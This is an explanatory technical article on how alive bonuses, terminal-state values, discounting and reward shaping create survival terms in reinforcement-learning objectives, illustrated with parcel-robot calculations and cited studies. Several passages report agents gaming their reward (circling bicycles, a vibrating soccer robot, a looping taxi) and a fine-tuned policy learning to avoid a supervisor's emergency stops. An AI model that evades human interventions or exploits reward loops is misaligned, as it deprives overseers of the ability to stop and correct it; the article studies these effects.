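# Survival-Probability Terms in Reinforcement Learning Objectives: How Reward Shaping and Value Estimation Create Them

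## How survival can enter an agent's objective

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use this method to fine-tune language models, play games and make robots walk. In many of these tasks an attempt can end early, for instance because the robot falls over. The total reward then depends partly on how long the attempt lasts, so training can push the agent to make attempts last longer or end sooner, even if nobody asked for either. A survival term is the part of the training objective that grows in proportion to the chance that the attempt is still running.

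### A robot with two routes

For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel across a factory hall. At each time step, its control program reads a state (the robot's location and the placement of its legs) and picks an action, which is a step in some direction. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. An episode is one run from the loading bay, and it ends when the robot delivers the parcel or falls. Delivery gives a reward of 10, while a fall and all other steps give no reward.

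The robot can walk around the edge of the hall, which takes 20 steps and carries no risk, or take a 5-step shortcut over a wet ramp. On one in five trips over the ramp, it slips and falls on the third step.

Comparing the routes requires the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. For the parcel robot, γ is 0.95, which makes the effects easier to see. If the first step carries no discount, the safe route returns 10 × 0.95^19 = 3.77. The shortcut returns 0.8 × 10 × 0.95^4 = 6.52 on average, so it is clearly the better route even with the risk of slipping.

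### The value of a state, and the zero at the end

An agent in training does not have these sums and has to estimate them. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and the network that estimates it is the critic. Most current methods do not wait for the episode to finish before they correct the critic. They take one step, observe the reward r and the next state s′, and move the old estimate towards a target:

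target = r + γ V(s′)

Bootstrapping means updating the estimate for one state with the agent's own estimate for the next. On the safe route, the agent learns the values backwards from delivery. The last step before delivery has a target of 10, the step before that 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, the one before that about 9.03, and so on down to 3.77 at the loading bay.

Nothing comes after the step that ends an episode, so the usual rule drops the second half of the target and keeps only r. This is equivalent to giving the terminal state a value of zero. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same convention as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0. The zero is a choice that seems reasonable for a delivered parcel, but training compares every non-terminal state with it.

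### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose an engineer, worried about falls, adds a bonus c to the reward on every step of the episode. Let N be the number of living steps, counting the one on which the episode ends. The bonus adds

c + cγ + cγ^2 + … + cγ^(N−1) = c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

to the return. N varies from run to run, so take the expectation:

expected extra return = [c/(1 − γ)] × S, where S = 1 − E[γ^N]

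The survival probability S is the probability that an episode is still running at a random time t, where each t = 0, 1, 2, … is chosen with probability (1 − γ)γ^t. The episode is still running when t < N, which has probability 1 − γ^N for a given N, so S is the average of 1 − γ^N over runs. A constant bonus of c per step therefore adds S to the objective, multiplied by a survival weight of c/(1 − γ). This weight can be large even when the bonus is small. At γ = 0.99, for example, a bonus of 0.1 per step has a survival weight of 10.

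In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in which each step has its own probability of continuing. They multiply the whole return by 1 − γ, so in their notation the survival weight is just the constant.

With no discounting (γ = 1) the sum is just c added N times, and the term becomes c times the expected episode length.

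For the parcel robot, S is 0.642 on the safe route and 0.210 on the shortcut. The robot could also stand still forever, which gives S = 1 if there is no time limit, or throw itself to the floor on the first step, which gives N = 1. The expected returns of the four policies are as follows.

| Constant c per step | Safe route | Shortcut | Stand still | Fall at once | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
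| −3 | −34.72 | −6.05 | −60 | −3 | Fall at once |
| 0 | 3.77 | 6.52 | 0 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 0.5 | 10.19 | 8.61 | 10 | 0.5 | Safe route |
| 1 | 16.60 | 10.71 | 20 | 1 | Stand still |

The bonus is the same for every step, good or bad, and doesn't depend on walking, ramps or parcels, yet the best policy is different in every row. The switch from the shortcut to the safe route comes at c ≈ 0.32, where the extra survival on the longer trip starts to outweigh the delay. Most of the gap in S comes from the safe route taking 20 steps instead of 5, and little of it comes from avoiding slips. An engineer who watched the robot change routes could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had learned to be careful.

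Delivery stops being worthwhile once the bonus c exceeds about 0.53. A robot one step from its destination can deliver, which earns 10 and ends the episode, or it can wait. Waiting forever is worth 20c, or 19c after one step's discount, and above that threshold 19c is more than 10. The bonus does what the engineer wanted only over a fairly narrow range of c.

A negative constant instead penalizes every step, which favors policies that finish early. A moderate penalty is useful because it makes the robot hurry. Below c ≈ −2.04, however, falling immediately gives a higher return than even the shortcut. If the ramp is closed and only the safe route remains, a penalty of 0.32 per step is enough to make falling over the best available policy.

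With no discounting (γ = 1) and c = 0, the safe route becomes the better choice, earning 10 points against the shortcut's 8. A penalty of 0.13 per step makes the shortcut better again. Without discounting, any positive bonus makes the return from standing still unlimited.

### Why the constant looks harmless

By a standard argument, adding a constant to every reward does not change which actions are best, but many people also apply this argument to tasks where it fails. A blog post, *Optimal value function of shifted rewards*, gives the steps. If adding c to every reward raises every action's value by the same amount k, the new one-step target is the old one plus c + γk. For the values to be consistent, c + γk must equal k, so k = c/(1 − γ). Since every action in every state gains the same k, the ranking of actions does not change.

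Adding c to the reward in every state includes the absorbing state, which has to receive c on every step forever. Code that ends the episode there implicitly resets the absorbing state's reward to 0. The post's example starts with a reward of 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, then subtracts 1 from every reward. In theory, this leaves the best policies unchanged. But if the episode ends at the goal, the task changes, because each step before the goal gives a reward of −1 and the agent should hurry to get there.

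According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the constant is safe if all possible runs starting from the same state have the same length. Tasks that never end and tasks of fixed length meet this condition, but tasks that finish when the agent reaches a goal typically do not.

Sometimes nobody chose the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers agents that learn a score for actions from human judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is better, then use that score as a reward. Adding a constant to the score doesn't change how well it fits the judgements, so the constant cannot be determined from the data. Yet the constant can determine whether ending an episode is desirable. One remedy in the paper is to add endless zero-reward steps after termination, so that every run has the same length.

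The terminal zero is adjustable too. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the value of the terminal state as a setting to tune. They let the absorbing state pay (1 − γ)V_T per step, which adds up to V_T over its endless future. An agent that gets there after N steps collects V_T scaled by γ^N, and the expectation of γ^N is 1 − S. Put this together with the bonus and the two contribute

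V_T + [c/(1 − γ) − V_T] × S

The V_T at the front is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best. The bracketed term is the survival weight, which rises if the designer increases the reward for living or lowers the value of having ended. Setting V_T = c/(1 − γ) makes the weight zero, which is the same condition the blog post requires. In the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a cart, the designer can give a reward of 1 at each step, or a reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 before that. With discounting, and with falling as the only way to end, both versions rank policies by S.

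### What a negative constant does in practice

Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, points out that giving termination a value of zero is neutral only if rewards average zero. If all rewards are positive, zero undervalues termination relative to continuing. It overvalues termination when all rewards are negative, giving the agent a reason to repeat its failures.

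Kobayashi tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent has to keep upright. The standard reward is positive and at most 10 per step, so subtracting 10 from every step made it negative. Kobayashi trained two algorithms for 2,000 episodes each, with 12 random seeds. In one simulator, the change reduced the mean return from 5,501 to 35.6 for one algorithm and from 8,662 to 35.5 for the other. These scores must be on the original scale, since totals on the shifted scale can't be positive. A return of 35 is roughly what the agent earns when the pendulum topples almost at once. A second simulator gave the same pattern.

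Kobayashi also ran a version without the zero, which bootstraps through the fall as if the episode had continued. On the negative reward, one algorithm's average rose from 35.5 to 6,443. The other stayed at 61, but it also did badly on the positive reward in this version. Removing the zero is therefore not a general fix, but it restored learning in one case where nothing else changed, which is decent evidence that the zero was responsible.

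The effect also appeared on hardware. Kobayashi hung a chain of five motorised joints from a bar, gave it a reward for swinging that was always negative, and ended the episode whenever a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after termination was set to zero, as is usual, the policy converged on exceeding the current limit as fast as possible.

Kobayashi attributes the problem to the conventional treatment of termination and says that an offset leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That is wrong for a task that can end, as the table above shows. The pendulum agents may well have found a nearly optimal policy for the task as coded.

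### Three things called a survival weight

People use "survival weight" and similar terms for three different things: a coefficient in the reward, the drop in estimated value when an episode ends, and the trained policy's tendency to avoid ending the episode.

The survival coefficient can be read from the reward function. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning locomotion from human movement, adds a constant survival reward at every step to encourage longer episodes and keep the total reward positive. The survival reward can also be part of another term. Milosevic and colleagues train simulated humanoids to walk with little muscular effort, using the reward 1 − effort. The agent receives the 1 at every step until the episode ends, so it is a full survival bonus. If the reward were −effort, each step would carry a penalty, and ending the episode early would avoid further penalties.

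The reward given at each step does not have to be constant, either. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), on choosing ventilator settings for patients, considers taking a reward due at the end of treatment and giving it at every step. This typically makes longer episodes more attractive, which is a problem when the aim is to get patients off the ventilator. The paper's ventilation reward avoids this problem because it shrinks to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. A reward for avoiding death does not shrink in that way, so the paper judges it unsuitable for use at each step.

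The loss from ending an episode is the critic's estimated value of continuing minus the value assigned to termination. Even with no survival bonus (c = 0), the parcel robot on the safe route would lose 3.77 by falling at the loading bay and 10 by falling one step short of delivery, because it would miss the delivery reward. With c = 0.5, the loss at the loading bay is 10.19, of which 6.42 comes from the bonus, but the critic's output doesn't separate the two parts. Critic error can also favor survival. If the critic overestimates the value of every nonterminal state by 2, each action that continues the episode gains 1.9 over an action that ends it.

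In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) isolated the survival-probability term. They fine-tune an existing policy while a supervisor presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong. In one test, on a simulated lunar lander, they set the added reward to zero, which should have left the policy unchanged. But their code marked each emergency stop as a termination, and the policy learned to avoid stops. Its success rate at landing collapsed.

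The problem came from the critic's target, so inspecting the reward would not have revealed it. On a stopped step, the target was −e, where e is the penalty for the stop, here zero. If the critic had kept the next state's value, the target would have been −e + γV(s′). Dropping V(s′) removed all the reward the policy could still have earned, and Pronovost and colleagues found that this loss dominated every other term. Their fix is to keep V(s′) and treat the stop as truncation, a break in the data rather than an end to the task.

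A disposition to survive is a trained policy's tendency to keep itself running, including in situations it did not meet in training. It is distinct from the bonus c, which is a number in the training code. The agent usually stops receiving the bonus when training ends, but its policy may or may not continue to act as if the bonus still applied.

Neither of the other two quantities settles that question, partly because training does not always produce the behaviour its objective favours. Milosevic and colleagues tried to improve a 22-muscle humanoid's policy with a survival critic as the only objective. Survival meant staying within limits on variables such as speed and joint torque. Measured survival did not increase, and task performance fell.

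Conversely, agents can appear to seek survival when their reward has no term for it. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), agents had to find their way along a path and, in one variant, received a small penalty for each step off it. The penalty did not change the theoretical best policy, because an agent can avoid leaving the path. But every agent finished training with a success rate of zero, moving among squares it had found to be safe for the full 128 steps of the episode. Episode length alone would suggest that the agents were trying to survive. Adding a bonus for exploring new situations brought two of the agent designs back to success rates of about 0.55 to 0.60, so the more likely explanation is that the penalty had stopped them exploring.

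A policy that does well in training may still have learned something other than what the reward describes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure where an agent in a new environment still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one it trained on. This can happen when another goal calls for similar behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards, which is the situation *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that it can happen even when the reward signal is perfectly correct. So a policy might develop a tendency to keep running even if its reward has no survival term, or learn some unrelated habit from a reward with a large one.

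The parcel robot trained with c = 0.5 walks around the hall instead of taking the wet ramp. It may have learned to make episodes last, to avoid wet floors, or just to follow the wall, and all three would look the same in the training hall. If the ramp were dry, a robot that had learned to avoid wet floors could take it, while a robot that had learned either of the other two behaviors would still go around. Distinguishing those two would require another change, such as adding a longer loop that leads away from the wall.

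## Discounting as a chance that the episode ends

The discount factor γ has so far been a weight on delayed reward. It can also be the probability, at each step, that the agent will still be there to collect the next reward. This reading is older than reinforcement learning. In *Stochastic Games*, Shapley (1953) studied two players who move through a set of positions. At each position, both choose an action, one pays the other an amount that depends on the position and the two actions, and the game then stops with a probability greater than zero. Play therefore ends after finitely many steps with probability 1, and the expected payoff is finite (*Stochastic game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

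Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, gives the bound. If s is the smallest stopping chance anywhere in the game and M the largest payment, the expected total is at most

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)^2 M + … = M/s

This is the usual geometric sum, with 1 − s in place of γ. The same factor makes the values computable. Updating two different guesses at the value of every position by one step of play shrinks the largest gap between them to at most 1 − s times its previous size. Repeated updating therefore converges to the same values from any starting guess.

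### A coin toss in place of a discount

Suppose one agent never dies and discounts by γ. A second agent doesn't discount at all, but after every step a coin toss ends its episode with probability 1 − γ. Both follow the same policy. The second agent reaches step t only if it has survived t tosses, which has probability γ^t. The coin ignores states and actions, so surviving it tells us nothing about where the agent is, and the expected reward at step t, given survival, is the same as the immortal agent's. Step t therefore contributes γ^t E[r_t] in both cases. Summing over t gives

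E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ^2 r_2 + …]

for both agents. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state this as an equality of value functions for every policy, state and action.

The conversion also works when ending the episode incurs a cost. *Deterministic control of randomly-terminated processes* (2013) considers a process that stops with probability p after each move and then incurs an exit cost q. This process is equivalent to an endless one with discount factor 1 − p, in which every move has an added cost of pq.

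For the parcel robot, γ = 0.95 is equivalent to a 5% chance per step that the episode ends. The safe route carries this risk 19 times before the delivery step, so the parcel arrives with probability 0.377. The shortcut carries it only four times but adds a real 20% chance of a slip, so the parcel arrives with probability 0.652. The robot therefore takes the shortcut, accepting a real risk of falling to reduce a risk that exists only because of discounting. Above γ ≈ 0.985, it takes the safe route.

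*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves generally that, when a task rewards only success and episodes can end early, discounting favours earlier success over likelier success. Setting γ = 1 removes this bias. In episodes of at most H steps, choosing γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) is enough to keep it below ξ. For H = 20 and ξ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.997.

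A constant γ makes the agent prefer earlier rewards, but it does not by itself make the agent prefer to stay alive, because the agent's actions cannot change the 1 − γ chance of ending that the discount represents at each step.

### When actions change the odds

Shapley's stopping chance was more general than this, since it could differ with the position and with both players' actions. A constant γ cannot represent a chance that varies in this way, as it would on a wet ramp. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) likewise cautions that the conversion assumes random termination outside the agent's control, and may be inaccurate if states or actions affect termination.

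The repair is to let the discount vary. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, attaches a discount to each transition, meaning each combination of state, action and next state. Writing γ_1, γ_2, … for the discounts the agent meets along the way, the return is

r_0 + γ_1 r_1 + γ_1 γ_2 r_2 + γ_1 γ_2 γ_3 r_3 + …

A discount of 0 removes all later rewards, so it has the same effect as termination without needing an absorbing state. White also shows that replacing a random discount with its average doesn't change any value. If an action ends the episode with probability 1 − q and otherwise keeps the ordinary discount γ, the average is γq. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) does the reverse for discounts that depend on the state, replacing a discount of λ with a probability of 1 − λ of moving to an absorbing copy of that state.

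Survival now multiplies whatever comes next:

value of an action = r + γq × V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the average value of the next state, given that the agent reaches one. Raising q by 0.01 adds 0.01 × γV(s′) to the expected return. When V(s′) is large and positive, even a small risk of ending lowers the expected return substantially. When V(s′) is zero, the agent has no reason to avoid ending the episode, and when it is negative, the agent does better if the episode ends.

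White's taxi example shows the last case. The taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. It receives a reward of −1 per step, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, and an extra penalty for turning. The zero discount is meant to mark the pickup as the end of a subtask. If it is assigned to the state "at the pickup point with the passenger aboard", the taxi collects the passenger, drives one square away, comes back, and repeats this forever. Each return to the pickup point excludes all later negative rewards from the taxi's discounted total. Coming back therefore gives a total of −2.6, which is higher than the total for going to the destination.

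If the discount of zero is applied to the pickup transition instead, the taxi delivers the passenger and earns a total reward of −8. Raising that discount to 0.1 improves the total slightly, to −7.7, because the taxi then considers some of the penalty for turning after the pickup when it chooses its approach.

### Multiplying and adding compared

A robot shuttles parcels indefinitely, again with γ = 0.95. Its fast gait earns 3 per step and has a 5% chance of falling at each step. Its careful gait earns 2 per step and has a 1% chance. Without falls, the returns would be 3/0.05 = 60 and 2/0.05 = 40. The survival probability S is (1 − γ)/(1 − γq), which is 0.513 for the fast gait and 0.840 for the careful one.

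If a fall ends the episode, the return is r/(1 − γq), which equals [r/(1 − γ)] × S, the fall-free return multiplied by the survival probability. In the additive version, someone sets the robot upright immediately after any fall, so it loses no reward, and the engineer adds 100 × S to the objective. S now refers to the time before the first fall.

| Reward per step (fast, careful) | Multiplied: fast | Multiplied: careful | Added: fast | Added: careful |
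|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 30.8 | 33.6 | 111.3 | 124.0 |
| 30, 20 | 307.7 | 336.1 | 651.3 | 484.0 |
| −2, −3 | −20.5 | −50.4 | 11.3 | 24.0 |

In the first row, the careful gait scores higher under both forms. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the choice under the multiplied form, but under the additive form the extra reward from hurrying outweighs the fixed-weight survival term, so the robot hurries. If 5 is subtracted from every reward instead, the careful gait still scores higher under the additive form. Under the multiplied form, the hurried gait, which falls sooner, scores higher, and falling on the first step would score higher still.

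The survival weight in the additive form needs retuning whenever the task reward is rescaled. The multiplied form adjusts automatically, but it favors survival only when the expected future return is positive.

In an episode that really does end, an ordinary alive bonus c raises r to r + c inside the product. This adds the survival term derived earlier to what the task itself contributes.

*Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) gives no reward during treatment and a reward of 1 at the end if the patient survives. It replaces the uniform γ with a survival probability that depends on the patient's state and the treatment chosen. The value of a treatment then estimates the patient's chance of survival, without weighting earlier outcomes more heavily.

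### Hazards of unknown size

The hazard rate is the standard measure of risk per unit of time. If s(t) is the probability of surviving to time t, the hazard rate is

h(t) = −(d/dt) ln s(t)

that is, the rate at which survivors are lost, as a proportion of those remaining. A constant hazard λ gives s(t) = e^(−λt). Matching this to γ^t gives λ = −ln γ, or about 0.051 for γ = 0.95 and 0.010 for γ = 0.99. Choosing one γ is thus equivalent to assuming a constant risk of exactly known size.

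An agent may not know the size. In an argument from 1998 that Fedus and colleagues build on, Sozou supposed that the hazard is constant within a lifetime but unknown, with an exponential distribution of mean k. The expected chance of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over that distribution:

s(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then much more slowly than any exponential. The decline slows because an agent that has survived a long time is probably in one of the safer worlds. Its expected hazard after t steps is k/(1 + kt). With k = 0.05, the expected hazard is 5% per step at the start, 2.5% after 20 steps and 0.8% after 100. Other beliefs about the hazard give other curves. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives 1/(1 + t/β)^α for a Gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, which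 is an exponential distribution when α = 1.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. Fedus and colleagues use the example of choosing between $1 million today and $1.1 million tomorrow, and between the same two offers a year later. At k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's offer is worth $0.92 million, so the immediate $1 million is worth more. For days 365 and 366, the values are about $13,500 and $14,800, so the later offer is worth more. Exponential discounting never causes this reversal, because delaying both offers by a year scales their values down by the same factor.

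They tested the idea in a toy environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among paths. Path i has length i² and pays i at the end. The agent trained with discounting and no hazard, then was tested without discounting in episodes that each had a hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with k = 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, against 0.566 for the best exponential agent. A single γ of 0.975 was enough to choose the right path, but not to value the others accurately. By the formulas above, a 100-step path paying 10 is worth 1.67, but its estimated value at γ = 0.975 is only 0.80.

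The hyperbolic agent's advantage depends on getting k about right. Its error was 0.814 when it assumed half the true k, 0.493 when it assumed twice the true k, and 1.281 when it assumed four times the true k. The last error is well above the best exponential agent's. When the hazard came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent was only slightly ahead, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266.

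Fedus and colleagues also tested a hyperbolic agent on 19 Atari games, and it beat a strong baseline on 14 of them. But an agent that learned values at many discount factors and acted on the values from a single exponential discount did about as well. The gain seems to have come from the extra learning targets rather than from better handling of risk.

Under hyperbolic discounting, any positive alive bonus gives unlimited return to an agent that can stand still forever, because the sum of 1/(1 + kt) over an endless future is infinite. The same happens with no discounting. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only episodes with finite returns.

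### Learning to predict the end

So far the chance of continuing has been a known number or distribution, but some agents learn it from data. A world model is a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, which lets the agent practise on imagined episodes. The first version of Dreamer, a well-known line of agents with world models, discounted imagined rewards by a constant γ (*Dream to Control*, 2019). With a constant γ, an imagined episode can continue past the point where the real one would have stopped. The agent may then optimise reward in states it can never reach, so *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a termination predictor.

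DreamerV2, in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), learns to predict the discount. The training target is 0.999 on steps within an episode and 0 on terminal steps, so the prediction approximates 0.999 times the chance of continuing. Endings are rare in the data, so the method chooses where training sequences start to ensure that enough of them include one. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as having separate predictors for reward and a continuation flag. Code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the flag through a separate discount for each imagined step, usually γ times 1 − done, where "done" marks an ending. This discount multiplies the entire return that follows.

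*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which trains a world model on videos and actions, then adds a policy and a reward model, and finally improves the policy by reinforcement learning in imagination.

Because the continuation estimate multiplies everything after it, small errors compound. The shuttling robot earns a reward of 3 per step with the fast gait and 2 with the careful gait. The fast gait's true chance of getting through a step is 0.95, but if the predictor estimates 0.96, the gait appears to be worth 34.1 instead of 30.8. That exceeds the careful gait's 33.6, so the robot chooses the riskier gait. It also does so if the predictor estimates the careful gait's chance as 0.98 instead of 0.99, which lowers that gait's apparent value to 29.0. The effect is larger when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.999, with a reward of 1 per step, wrongly predicting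 a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending at each step cuts the estimated value of an endless future from 1,000 to about 500.

When rewards are positive, an agent whose model misses a possible ending takes too many risks, and one whose model predicts a false ending avoids a safe place. When rewards are negative, the effects reverse, and the agent seeks out states where the model wrongly predicts an ending, much like the taxi's pickup point. Training also makes these errors matter more than their average size suggests, because it searches for actions with high imagined returns, and some of those returns are high only because the predictor is wrong.

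### Survival as the goal

A designer may also want survival for its own sake. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, takes this as the whole problem: choose the policy with the highest probability of staying alive for T steps in a row. In each state s_t the agent has some probability p_t of being alive at the next step, and a run's chance of surviving throughout is the product of these. Reinforcement learning maximises sums, so Yoshida makes the reward log p_t. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

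log P(alive throughout) = log E[p_0 × p_1 × … × p_(T−1)] ≥ E[log p_0 + log p_1 + … + log p_(T−1)]

The right-hand side is the ordinary return for the reward log p_t. Raising it raises a lower bound on the log-probability of survival. Yoshida derives the same bound by a longer route that also identifies the gap between the two sides. This gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the distribution of runs the policy produces and that distribution conditioned on the agent surviving. If every run is equally dangerous, conditioning on survival doesn't change the distribution, so the gap is zero.

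Otherwise, maximising the bound can select the wrong policy. Suppose policy A gives a 50% chance of survival on every run, while policy B gives 90% on half its runs and 20% on the rest. B survives more often, 55% of the time, but A has the higher expected log-survival probability, −0.69 against −0.86, so it earns more reward. The log-survival reward penalises very dangerous runs more than the stated goal does, which might be useful in practice but makes it a different goal.

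Yoshida tested this on a 3 × 3 grid with two objects. Eating one recharges the agent's battery by 5, and eating the other halves the agent's chance of surviving the next step. The battery loses 1 per step, and the survival probability also depends on the battery level E, as exp(−(E − 60)²/1000). Taking the log turns this term into a quadratic penalty, −(E − 60)²/1000, and eating the wrong object adds −0.69. Yoshida reports that the agent learned survival behaviour from this reward.

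The reward is the log of a probability, so it is never positive, and ending the episode at death would bring back the problem Kobayashi had with negative rewards. Yoshida's derivation avoids this by summing the reward over a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent would have died. If death were given the usual value of zero, the agent would receive −1.6 per step at a battery level of 20 but 0 once dead.

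### Survival as not having arrived

Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for something the agent should avoid. In their setting a robot has to reach a goal, each step that leaves it outside the goal region earns −1, and the episode ends on arrival. "Survival" means that the robot has not arrived yet. If T is the number of penalised steps, the value of an action is

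Q = −[P(T > 0) + γP(T > 1) + γ^2 P(T > 2) + …]

This is the earlier identity for a constant reward, with c = −1, so the survival weight is −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99. If only reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent cannot escape the penalties by falling on the way.

The method comes from Survival Value Learning, an earlier 2026 framework that borrows from medical statistics. It replaces bootstrapping with a network trained to estimate a hazard, here the chance of arriving at step t given no earlier arrival. Multiplying one minus the hazard for each step gives the survival probabilities, and the formula above turns these into a value. Runs that never reach the goal are still useful, because a recording that stops after 200 steps without an arrival shows that T is more than 200. A clinical trial can use data from patients who are alive when it closes in the same way.

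If the episode ends when the robot reaches its goal, what happens afterwards has no effect on the value, so a robot minimising its time to arrival gains nothing by slowing down. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found that a simulated humanoid lunged at its target and fell over on arrival. They addressed this by counting the goal as reached only after the robot had matched it for k consecutive steps. Simple ant-like robots in one maze did well even with k = 1, but for the humanoid and one of the arm tasks, larger networks improved the time spent at the goal only with a higher k. The leading contrastive method learns to distinguish states that lead to a goal from those that do not. With the k-step requirement, their method matched it on manipulation tasks and beat it by a factor of 2 to 8 on long locomotion tasks.

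## Shaping rewards and the value of final states

An agent that earns a reward only for success may have to succeed by accident before it can learn anything. To speed up learning, engineers add shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for apparent progress. These can give the agent a reason to prolong its episode even if none of them is a bonus for staying alive. A theorem from 1999 gives a safe way to add them, but in episodes that end, its guarantee depends on how the designer treats the final state.

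### Agents that circled for reward

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. An engineer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. The agent can repeat this for as long as the episode lasts, and its total reward eventually exceeds 100.

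*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in which a soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A loop with positive total reward acts much like an alive bonus that the agent can collect only in one place. Reaching the goal would end the episode, so the agent would stop collecting that reward.

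### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several of these bugs to the form of the shaping reward. Their remedy starts from a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's row, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to the reward for a step forward, but they also subtract 3 from the reward for a step back. Going forward and back now gives a total reward of −2, the same as before shaping.

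The general proof adds up the extra rewards over an endless run:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ^2[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + … = −Φ(s_0)

The agent gains γΦ(s_1) when it arrives at s_1 and loses the same amount when it leaves. Every later potential cancels in the same way if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and no action can change the starting state.

The same sum works from any state. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, the action's shaped value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen notes, this holds for every policy, not only the best one, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original.

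Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The optimal value function is a natural choice of potential because it makes the shaped value of every state zero, so the agent can judge a move by its immediate reward. This function is unknown before training, so designers use an estimate. Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, for example, uses the agent's current estimates. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues used a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. This is zero at the goal, the only place where an episode could end, so the experiment avoided the difficulty described next.

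### The remainder at the end of an episode

If an episode stops after N steps, the agent arrives at the last state s_N but never leaves it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the sum of the shaping rewards is then

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The new first term depends on where the episode ends and how long it takes, and the agent's actions can change both.

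Grześ gives an example with two goals, each one step away from a state with potential 0. The wrong goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, while the right goal has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward is 1000γ for reaching the wrong goal and 100 + 10γ for reaching the right one. The wrong goal's shaped reward is larger when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. At γ = 0.95, it is 950, compared with 109.5 for the right goal.

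Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward on the last move. That leaves a total of γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) − Φ(s_0), which still depends on the state before the last. The 2017 paper instead sets the potential of the last state to zero, so the last shaping reward becomes −Φ(s_(N−1)). After discounting, this cancels the first term, and the total is again −Φ(s_0). The state keeps its usual potential in any episode that passes through it and continues.

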